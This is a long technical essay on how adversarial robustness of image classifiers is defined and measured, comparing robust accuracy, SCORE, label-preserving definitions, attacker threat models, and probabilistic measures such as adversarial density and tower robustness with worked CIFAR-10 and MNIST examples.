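Several proposals would repair the standard definition without requiring a label for every input. One gives each input its own radius. In the 0-to-1 example, we could use a radius of 0.05 for inputs far from the border at 0.50 and shrink it for closer inputs so that the ball stops just short of the border. An input at 0.48 would get a radius just under 0.02.

The ranking then becomes much more sensible. The perfect classifier's corrupted-instance risk falls from 10% to 0%. The late classifier's falls to 7%, because inputs from 0.50 to 0.57 still fail, and the constant classifier's stays at 50%.

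But no ball now crosses the border, so the test misses every invariance-based example. It doesn't detect that the late classifier wrongly outputs A when an input moves from 0.48 to 0.51. Choosing the radii also requires knowing where the border is, as with the one-pixel images earlier.

### Making robustness fit accuracy

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, changed the target that a network learns from, starting from probabilities instead of single labels. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 60% for an image x and 80% for its neighbour x′. Standard adversarial training compares the network's probability on x′ with 60%, the figure for x, so it penalises a network that correctly gives 80%. When x′ is also a training image, it pulls the network's probability on x towards 80%. The network can reduce these penalties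 by giving more similar probabilities across the ball, but those probabilities are less accurate.

Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's probability on x′ with the correct probability for x′. The worst point in the ball still determines the penalty, but a network with the correct probabilities everywhere now has zero error. SCORE is thus a version of the error-region definition for probabilities.

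Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real images, so Pang and colleagues related SCORE to the standard error, which they can estimate. Let C be the largest change in the correct probabilities inside a ball, averaged over inputs. If we measure differences between probabilities with a true distance, the triangle inequality gives

|standard error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ standard error + C.

Reducing a large standard error therefore lowers the upper limit on SCORE, but once the standard error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit. In a toy task where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at about the point where the standard error fell below C. At a standard error of 0.05, SCORE would have to be at least 0.07. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why adversarially trained networks often get worse when trained too long.

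For real networks, they replaced the usual loss with a squared difference between probabilities. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255 and a million generated training images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with an earlier method had 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% robust accuracy. Their version reached 88.10% and 61.51%. Some of the improvement came from putting less weight on robustness. In their own runs, reducing that weight from 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.89% and barely affected robust accuracy.

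These gains are useful, but the method doesn't fix the flaw in the test. Pang and colleagues keep the usual measure of robust accuracy because they assume that the most probable label stays the same inside a ball, even if the probabilities change. This assumption holds when the probability of "cat" goes from 60% to 80%, since "cat" is the best label for both images. If there are only two classes and the probability goes from 45% to 55%, the best label changes, and a network that changes its prediction to match fails the test. In the 0-to-1 example, the perfect classifier would still score 10%.

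*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020), by contrast, treats robustness and accuracy as separate goals. The constant classifier can then be perfectly robust despite its ordinary error of 50%, because that error counts only against its accuracy. This definition is consistent, but under it a high robustness score isn't a reason to trust a classifier's answers.

### Requiring an unchanged label

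Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes dropping the distance limit and requiring an unchanged true label instead. Suppose a classifier is right about x. A changed image x′ is then adversarial if:

1. the oracle gives x′ the same label as x;
2. the classifier gives x′ a different label.

Borji argues that a system should withstand rotation, blur and other large changes that leave the class intact, whether or not people notice them, since nobody inspects every image an automated system receives. The oracle is a human expert or an accurate measurement, and Borji explicitly excludes the average viewer.

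The definition no longer relies on the label-preservation assumption, and a deceptive image that really shows a new class doesn't count against the classifier. But without the limit, one mistake anywhere in a class makes the whole class fail, as with the trivial aligned distance described earlier. The late classifier, for example, is wrong about 0.51, whose true label is B. Every other B has the same true label, so 0.51 is an adversarial example for every B that the classifier gets right.

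Borji proposes plotting accuracy against the size of a change, such as rotation or blur. A good classifier's accuracy would fall slowly as the change grew. This seems a better guide to how a system will behave than a single score at an l-infinity distance of 8/255, though someone still has to check that each changed image keeps its label.

Like varying radii, the definition excludes invariance-based examples, because their true label has changed. Borji recommends separately testing accuracy on a wider range of inputs, including nonsensical ones. Together, the two tests cover much of what the error-region definition covers, and they require the same true labels, which are missing.

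### Choosing a definition for a purpose

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons for studying defences: to stop real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human-level ability. It adds that the reason should determine how to evaluate a defence. The reason should also determine which definition of robustness to use.

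| Aim | What matters | Suitable definition |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether an attacker can cause a harmful mistake | Error region, over everything the attacker could submit |
| Tolerance of noise | Whether the classifier recovers what was there before the damage | Corrupted instance |
| Agreement with human perception | Whether the answer follows what people see | Error region, with people as the oracle |
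| Consistency | Whether nearly identical inputs get the same answer | Prediction change |

The corrupted-instance definition makes most sense when something has damaged an input and we want to know what it was originally. If rain smears a handwritten 3 on an envelope, the post office wants the answer "3" even if the smear now looks like a 5. For this purpose, the perfect classifier's 10% is not a flaw in the definition, because if noise may have moved a number by up to 0.05 and we receive 0.51, nobody can be sure whether it was originally an A or a B.

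However, ordinary noise, such as a smear from rain, isn't chosen to cause the most damage, so we usually want to know how often a classifier fails on it. We can infer little about that frequency from a single misclassified point in the ball.

Defining robustness as agreement with human perception requires the opposite treatment of the smeared digit. If people see a 5, the classifier should answer "5". Once changes are large enough to alter what people see, the same definition can't require both tolerance of noise and agreement with people.

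### Attackers who don't need small changes

Security has been the most common justification for research on small changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined whether real attackers are limited to such changes. They found that well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules, in which an attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small pixel distance. They then looked for real situations that fit different limits on an attacker.

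| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to see the change | None that they found compelling |
| The content of a given image or video must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input mustn't arouse suspicion | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advert |
| The input must deliver some content, in any form | Email spam and malware |
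| No limit | Using a false face to unlock a stolen phone |

People who watch an illegal stream will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the attacker does not need to hide the change. Spammers can design an image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

The usual motivating examples are also weak. Papers often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that covering the sign or knocking it over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Stop signs also fall over by themselves, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

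An even simpler attack is to submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard mislabels 6.4% of unaltered test images, while the best ordinary classifiers mislabel 0.5%. An attacker submitting random photographs would need about 16 attempts on average to find one that the robust network mislabels, and about 200 for the best ordinary classifiers.

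Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading MNIST defence against attackers who only had to keep the digit readable. When attackers could change the background without limit, the defended network got every digit wrong. Drawing a line across the image at random took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

This is a strong case against treating robust accuracy as a general measure of security, but it doesn't show that small changes never matter. Gilmer and colleagues describe their examples as sketches and allow that a realistic case where small changes matter may emerge. Subtlety can also help attackers even when they don't need it, for instance by delaying detection.

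Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces just one altered image for each original, a negligible part of the space of images, yet that image fools most undefended networks. He also thought that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often an attacker is present.

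For the CIFAR-10 figures, let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered within 8/255. If attacks always succeed against the ordinary classifier, its accuracy is 99.5% × (1 − p). The robust network's accuracy is 93.6% × (1 − p) + 75.28% × p. The two are equal when p is about 7%, so the robust network is the better choice only if attacks are more common than that. The calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the ball, an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues found hard to justify.

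### Why failure on trivial changes still matters

A network that calls a panda a gibbon after an invisible change to the image has made a mistake, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. The mistake shows that the network doesn't recognise pandas the way people do, and the network may also fail in situations that are harder to test. Gilmer and colleagues largely agree. They write that errors found by such attacks "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and suggest presenting the research as a contribution to machine learning rather than security.

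*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly treats the risk from small changes as a simpler substitute for the worst-case behaviour we care about. According to the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also meant the pixel-distance test as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

So far, this hope has mostly failed. The best defences train classifiers directly against the test, and the protection often doesn't extend to other changes, such as the small spatial distortions in the ImageNet-100 experiments described earlier.

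The argument from trivial changes also works only when the changes are trivial, and a change of 0.3 on MNIST isn't. Misclassifying an image after an invisible change proves that a network has a defect, but classifying it correctly doesn't prove that the defect is gone, because the network may have learned to ignore small changes without learning what a panda looks like.

### Human and machine categories

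Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer some evidence about whether robust accuracy reflects this deeper defect. For each class, they studied the set of images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed that threshold.

They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across. If the samples vary by amounts λ₁, λ₂ and so on along independent directions, with each λ a variance, the effective number of dimensions is

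(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the variance is 1 in ten directions and 0 in all the others, this gives 10² ÷ 10 = 10. If all the variance is in one direction, it gives 1.

CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have about 10 effective dimensions. For an ordinary network with no robust accuracy, the images it confidently assigns to a class have about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Most of these images look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a network's "cat" set fills so much of image space that every dog photograph is close to it, and that this is why adversarial examples are so easy to find.

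If this is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, none of which was trained to reduce the number of dimensions. In the most robust networks, that number fell to about 250. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer from random noise, all in classes where its sets had unusually few dimensions.

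Apart from a simplified geometric model, the evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. The comparison with people is also uneven, because photographs are only some of the images that people would accept as cats. People still recognize a cat when faint noise is added to the image, so the full human category must extend at least a little way in every direction. The sampling method may also exaggerate the contrast. If a network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment to random noise, the samples will be nearly as spread out as the original noise.

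Even so, the pattern gives some support to the idea that robust accuracy reflects how well a network's categories match human ones. It also exposes a gap in every definition that covers only images near test images. If a network classifies an image of pure noise as a cat with high confidence, that is a mistake by any human standard, but the image is too far from any photograph to be in an epsilon-ball around one. Even for the network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, most classes included images that people would see as noise.

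## What a proportion of adversarial examples measures

A test image lowers robust accuracy by the same amount whether its epsilon-ball contains one adversarial example or is full of them. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how common adversarial examples are. But "10% adversarial" could mean that 10% of test images have an adversarial example nearby, or that 10% of the images near one test image are adversarial. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

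### Counting test images

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) defines two measures using the l-infinity distance from each test image to the nearest input on which the classifier's answer changes. The **adversarial frequency** is the share of test images for which this distance is at most epsilon. The **adversarial severity** is the average distance for those images. A smaller average is worse because smaller changes are enough to change the classifier's answer.

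If a classifier labels every test image correctly, its adversarial frequency is 100% minus its robust accuracy. Attacks can therefore only give a lower bound on the frequency.

Bastani and colleagues found that the proportion of images for which an adversarial example is found depends heavily on the attack. They tested LeNet, a small network for reading digits, on the 10,000 MNIST test images with an epsilon of 20/255. The fast gradient sign method found an adversarial example for one image. The search method of Szegedy and colleagues found them for 1.32% of images, and a new method found them for 7.15%.

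In a small region around each image, the scores of a network like LeNet are exact weighted sums of the pixel values, so the new method can use standard techniques to find the nearest point in that region where the network's answer changes. It does not search the rest of the ball, and it checks only the network's second choice of label, so even 7.15% may be too low.

The choice of attack also affects whether a defence seems to work. Bastani and colleagues gave the network two rounds of extra training on adversarial examples from the older search. The frequency fell by a quarter when measured with that search, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the new method, so the network had mostly learned to resist the older search.

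Bastani and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% clean accuracy had an adversarial frequency of at least 61.5%. They assumed that changes of up to 20/255 don't affect how people classify an image, which is doubtful for CIFAR-10, where 20/255 is 2.5 times the usual limit. But the adversarial examples they found were only 2.82/255 away on average, so most of these failures probably don't depend on that assumption.

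### Measuring one ball

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines **adversarial density** as the share of inputs in a ball around a given input that are adversarial examples. Density describes a single ball, but we can average it over a test set.

Suppose two networks label every unaltered test image correctly. The "speckled" network has adversarial examples near every test image, but they fill only a millionth of the ball around each one. The "patchy" network has adversarial examples near only 10% of test images, but they fill half of the ball around each of those images.

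| | Speckled network | Patchy network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial frequency | 100% | 10% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Average adversarial density | 0.0001% | 5% |

An attacker who can search the balls will fool the speckled network on every image and the patchy network on one image in 10. Random noise will fool the speckled network once in a million tries and the patchy network once in 20. We can't say which network is more robust until we know whether an attacker or random noise will change the images.

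The same reversal can happen with a single image. Baluta and colleagues draw two classifiers that both label an image correctly. The classifier whose nearest adversarial example is farther away mislabels most of the ball around the image, while the other labels most of it correctly.

They argue that the second classifier is a better basis for randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them, and returns the most common label. With smoothing, the first classifier mislabels the image because it gets most of the noisy copies wrong, while the second still labels the image correctly.

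### Allowing rare failures

The **probabilistic robustness** of a classifier at an input is the probability that its answer stays correct when we perturb the input at random, using a stated distribution. If the distribution is uniform over the epsilon-ball and we count every wrong answer in the ball as adversarial, this probability is 100% minus the adversarial density. Zhao's 2025 survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists 15 papers that estimate this or a related quantity, starting with a 2019 paper by Stefan Webb and colleagues.

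*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turns the probability into a pass or a fail by adding a **tolerance level**. A network fails on an image only if the share of random perturbations that cause a wrong answer is above this level. With a tolerance of 1%, the speckled network passes on every image and the patchy network passes on 90%. With a tolerance of 50%, both pass on every image.

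With a tolerance of zero, the measure equals robust accuracy for 8-bit images, because uniform noise has some chance of producing every image in the ball. If pixel values are continuous, a single adversarial point has no volume, so a classifier can meet a tolerance of zero and still have an adversarial example in the ball.

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training is too conservative because it gives rare perturbations as much weight as common ones. They prove that, in some high-dimensional settings, a classifier can be probabilistically robust without losing clean accuracy. They also show that learning to be probabilistically robust takes no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas learning to resist worst-case perturbations can take arbitrarily many more. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 1%, their training method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.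 It also needed much less computation than adversarial training.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that someone has to choose and justify the tolerance level, and that a higher level inflates the score. They propose **tower robustness**, which has no tolerance level. It is the probability that the classifier assigns a random test image's label to a random point in that image's epsilon-ball. For the patchy network it is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, and for the speckled network it is 99.9999%. The name comes from the tower law in probability, which lets us find an overall average by averaging the group averages.

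The share of images a network passes at a given tolerance puts limits on its tower robustness. Suppose a network passes on 95% of images with a tolerance of 1%. At worst, it misclassifies 1% of each ball around those images and all of every other ball, so its tower robustness is 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%. At best, it makes no mistakes in the balls that pass and misclassifies just over 1% of each of the others, so its tower robustness is about 99.95%.

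Mu and Lim calculated limits like these, widened to allow for sampling error, for networks trained in six ways. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, the network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues had the highest lower limit, at over 90.6%. Ordinary adversarial training came second, at just above 80%. A network trained to be easy to certify had one of the lowest lower limits, even though certificates give the strongest guarantee against an attacker.

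Removing the tolerance level makes networks easier to compare but hides how their failures are distributed. A third network that misclassifies 5% of every ball has a tower robustness of 95%, the same as the patchy network. In a hospital, the patchy network would be unreliable for one patient in ten and safe for the rest, while the third network would be slightly unreliable for everyone. A tolerance of 10% distinguishes them, because the third network passes on every image and the patchy network on only 90%.

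### Why low density doesn't stop an attacker

Adversarial examples can be extremely rare and still very easy to find. Suppose a simple classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight either 1 or −1. For one image, the score is 10, and the classifier is correct as long as the score stays positive. Epsilon is 8/255.

Uniform noise moves each value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, with a standard deviation of 8/255 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.018. The variances of independent changes add, so the standard deviation of the score is √3072 × 0.018 ≈ 1.0. To change the answer, noise would have to lower the score by about ten standard deviations. The probability of this is about 10⁻²³, so at a billion noisy copies per second, finding the first failure would take about three million years on average.

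An attacker doesn't have to wait, because moving every value by the full epsilon can lower a score like this by about 96, as calculated earlier. Lowering it by 10 takes a change of about a tenth of epsilon, or less than one level, in each value. If the image has to use whole levels, the attacker can instead change about 2,550 of the values by one level each.

The difference arises because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the score the same way. In an image with n values, the effect of noise grows with √n and the effect of an attack grows with n. The largest change an attacker can make to this kind of score is √(3n) times the standard deviation from uniform noise. This ratio is 96 for CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, and 672 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the gap widens at higher resolutions.

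Sampling can't show how large the gap is for a particular classifier. Suppose a second classifier uses only one of the 3,072 values and gives it a weight of 55.4. Under uniform noise, its score also has a standard deviation of about 1, but an attacker can lower the score by at most 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7. If both classifiers start with a score of 10, the attacker can fool the first but not the second. The density of adversarial examples is about 10⁻²³ for the first and zero for the second, and no realistic number of random draws could distinguish the two.

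Even with randomized smoothing, a low density of adversarial examples throughout a ball doesn't guarantee a constant answer across it. If an attacker uses the whole budget against the first classifier, the score falls from 10 to about −86. Noise changes the score by only about 1, so nearly all noisy copies of the altered image are also misclassified. Smoothing can certify a constant answer within some radius, but that radius may be smaller than the ball's.

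### Noise and attacks on real networks

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet18, with uniform noise and with a ten-step attack. The table covers only test images that the network labelled correctly before any change. The noise column gives the average share of noisy copies that the network still labelled correctly, and the attack column gives the share of images on which the attack failed.

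| Largest change to any value | Correct under uniform noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, noise causes an error in 0.7% of tries, but the attack succeeds on more than 93% of images. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap with four network designs on three datasets. At 16/255, the networks correctly classified between 83% and 97% of copies with uniform noise, but at most 0.02% of images under the stronger AutoAttack.

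Noise changes these networks' answers far more often than it changes the weighted sum's. One likely reason is that some photographs are already close to the decision boundary. If one image in 70 had a score near zero, noise would change the answer about half the time on those images, which alone would produce an error rate of about 0.7%.

The ResNet18 labels 87.72% of unaltered test images correctly. Since 99.30% of the noisy copies of those images keep the correct label, its tower robustness at 8/255 is at least 0.8772 × 0.9930 ≈ 87%, but its robust accuracy is at most 0.8772 × 0.0633 ≈ 5.6%. With noise this faint, tower robustness mostly measures ordinary accuracy.

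Density can still carry some information about attacks. Baluta and colleagues define "adversarial hardness" as the largest epsilon at which an image's adversarial density stays below a chosen small threshold. They found that this hardness correlates strongly with how much leading attacks need to change the image, and they suggest using it to compare the robustness of two networks.

The weighted sum shows how this can happen. With weights of 1 and −1 and a score of 10, the density reaches 0.1% when epsilon is about 26/255, but an attacker needs an epsilon of less than 1/255. Doubling the score doubles both figures, so hardness ranks images correctly even though it overstates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of about 31. For the classifier that uses only one value, the two figures are almost equal. Hardness is therefore a good guide to attacks only when the networks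 we compare spread their sensitivity across pixels in a similar way.

Zhao reports that three training methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness, including the one from Robey and colleagues, only slightly improve robustness to worst-case attacks. A network trained to ignore random noise could therefore have a much lower density of adversarial examples without being much harder to attack.

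### What random samples can prove

We can estimate density without knowing how a network works, by drawing random points from the ball and counting the wrong answers. Because the points are random, the result doesn't depend on how good an attack is.

Suppose we draw 1,000 points and find no mistakes. If the true density were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the density is below about 0.3%. If one of the 1,000 points is a mistake, the limit rises to about 0.47%. Mu and Lim use this calculation, an exact binomial test, instead of an approximation that can be unreliable when failures are rare.

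When there are no failures, the upper limit on the density is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws. To show that a density is below one in a million, we therefore need about three million draws without a failure. According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image. Even if none fail, 100 draws only show that the density is below about 3%, so they can't confirm that a particular image passes at a 1% tolerance. Using 100 draws per image can still give a useful average over many images.

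The number of draws also depends on how close the density is to the limit we want to check. Baluta and colleagues consider testing whether a density is at most 10%, with 99% confidence and a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. A standard calculation requires more than 55 million draws per image, which would take over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a large network. Their tool, PROVERO, runs a series of tests that need fewer draws and stops as soon as one is conclusive. They report that it can handle large networks within an hour.

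For extremely rare failures, simple counting is hopeless. The estimator that Webb and colleagues introduced uses a technique called adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the case of the weighted sum, we would:

1. Draw random noise and keep the tenth of the draws that lower the score the most.
2. Make random changes to those draws, rejecting any change that brings the score back above the level they had reached.
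3. Keep the lowest tenth of the results, and repeat until the score falls below zero.

If this takes 23 rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1²³ = 10⁻²³. The method can thus estimate a density so small that a billion ordinary draws would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

A limit on density applies only to the image and the distribution we sampled. If we test 10,000 images with 1,000 draws each, and every image has a true density of 0.3%, about 500 of them will show no failures by chance. Even when the density is low, the number of adversarial examples can be huge. For a CIFAR-10 image and an epsilon of 8/255, the number of images in 0.3% of the ball can have more than 3,770 digits.

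### Choosing the noise

Cameras and scanners don't produce uniform noise, though it is convenient to use. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on probabilistic robustness assumes the distribution of perturbations is known, which it rarely is in practice. They instead use the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of distributions.

To estimate it, they train a noise model to make the network fail as often as possible within the l-infinity limit. The model is a mixture of bell curves that produces coarse patterns, which they enlarge to the size of the image. They try noise that ignores the image and noise that depends on its label, its content, or both.

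| Noise at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.30% |
| Learned, the same for every image | 91.10% |
| Learned, depends on the label | 86.51% |
| Learned, depends on the content | 95.01% |
| Learned, depends on both | 90.98% |

Learned noise caused up to 19 times as many errors as uniform noise, so accuracy under one kind of noise can greatly overstate accuracy under another. The choice of noise can also change which network ranks first. Of four CIFAR-10 networks tested at 16/255, the ResNet18 was the most accurate under uniform noise (97.21%) and a ResNet50 was third (94.94%). Under learned noise, the ResNet50 was first (86.84%) and the ResNet18 was third (76.29%).

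The table shows that Wang and colleagues' estimate can be too high, although they describe it as conservative. Noise that may depend on an image's content includes noise that is the same for every image, so the worst noise of the first kind must be at least as damaging as the worst of the second. Yet the estimate for content-dependent noise is higher, at 95.01% compared with 91.10%, so the training must have missed more damaging distributions. The true minimum is no higher than these estimates and could be much lower.

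The minimum also depends on which noise distributions we allow. Wang and colleagues prove that it is never below robust accuracy, and that the two are equal if we allow every distribution, including one that always makes the same change to a given image, which is simply an attack. To keep the measure distinct from robust accuracy, we have to decide which distributions are realistic, and that requires some of the knowledge about real noise that the method was meant to do without.

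Another approach is to test the disturbances we expect. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this with PathMNIST, a collection of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. The paper uses six kinds of natural damage, such as blur and changes in brightness, instead of points from an l-infinity ball.

A ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when images were out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on the unaltered images and more robust when images were out of focus (72.32%), but about the same under motion blur (40.74%). For these two networks, robustness varied much more with the kind of alteration than with the choice of network.

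These results are more useful to a hospital than a score for uniform noise, if the simulated blur resembles what its equipment produces. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason to score the answers against the original labels, because blurring an image doesn't change the tissue on the slide, and the doctor wants to know what that tissue is. But if the blur is so severe that no pathologist could identify the tissue, a network that fails isn't doing worse than a person would.

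### When a neighbour has a different true label

Density usually relies on the original image's label, so correct answers can count as mistakes, just as they can in robust accuracy. In the earlier task with numbers from 0 to 1, the true label changes from A to B at 0.50 and epsilon is 0.05. The ball around 0.48 runs from 0.43 to 0.53. A perfect classifier labels everything from 0.50 to 0.53 as B, but the original label is A, so 30% of the ball counts as adversarial.

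At the border, half of the ball counts as adversarial. This share falls steadily to zero at a distance of 0.05. It averages 25% over the 10% of inputs in this range, which makes the average over all inputs 2.5%. So even a perfect classifier has a tower robustness of 97.5%.

Average density has a smaller error for the perfect classifier than robust accuracy, which gives it 90%. Average density also ranks the classifiers better. The perfect classifier and the late one, which switches at 0.52, have the same robust accuracy, but their average densities are 2.5% and 2.9%. The constant classifier has an average density of 50%. A small tolerance level barely helps in this task, since the perfect classifier still fails on 9.8% of inputs with a tolerance of 1%.

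In one dimension, a random change often crosses a nearby border, but a photograph has thousands of values, so random noise moves it very little in any particular direction. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog have 3072 values each and differ by 0.25 in every value, so the straight-line distance between them is √3072 × 0.25 ≈ 13.9. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 moves the cat towards or away from the dog by about 0.018, roughly 0.1% of that distance. The rest of the noise goes in other directions, and people see it as faint grain.

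Handwritten digits show the same thing with much larger changes. People could turn 26% of MNIST digits into different ones by hand without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Suppose one such change requires brightening 50 particular pixels by at least 0.2 each. If we add independent uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to every pixel, each of the 50 has a one-in-six chance of brightening by that much, so the chance that they all do is about 10⁻³⁹. Even if they all did, the noise in the surrounding pixels might hide the new stroke.

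This argument is geometric, and nobody has directly measured how much of the ball around a photograph people would relabel. One exception is an image that already looks half like a cat and half like a dog, which might change class with very little noise. Learned noise can form patterns that uniform noise almost never produces, so its effect on the true label needs a separate check. As the set of allowed distributions grows, the lowest probabilistic robustness approaches robust accuracy and has the same problem with labels.

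Rare changes of label have little effect on density. If 0.1% of a ball has a different true label from the original image, the measured density differs from the true share of mistakes by at most 0.1 percentage points. Robust accuracy has no such bound, because a single image in the ball can change whether the classifier counts as robust on the original image.

Density has this protection because it gives almost no weight to rare, carefully chosen changes, including those that turn one digit into another and those that attackers use. The table compares density with the other measures, all scored against the original image's label.

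| Measure | What it establishes | What it assumes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, from attacks | An upper limit on the share of test images that get the test label throughout the ball | The true label is the same throughout the ball | Whether a better attack would succeed on more images |
| Certified robustness | The answer is constant throughout the ball | Nothing about true labels, unless we count a certificate as a success | Whether that answer is correct throughout the ball |
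| Adversarial frequency, from attacks | A lower limit on the share of test images with an adversarial example nearby | The true label stays the same where the answer changes | How much of each ball is adversarial |
| Adversarial density, from sampling | An upper limit, with a stated confidence, on the adversarial share of one ball | Few images in the ball have a different true label | Whether an attacker can find an adversarial example |
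| Probabilistic robustness with a tolerance level | An estimate of the share of images on which random changes rarely cause mistakes | The stated distribution matches the real disturbances | What happens in failures rarer than the tolerance |
| Tower robustness | An estimate of the chance of a correct answer on a random neighbour of a random image | Uniform noise is a fair test, and few neighbours have a different true label | Whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few images |
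| Lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of distributions | An upper limit, apart from sampling error, on how well the classifier does under the worst noise in the set | The set includes the real noise, and that noise rarely changes the true label | How much worse the most damaging noise in the set is |
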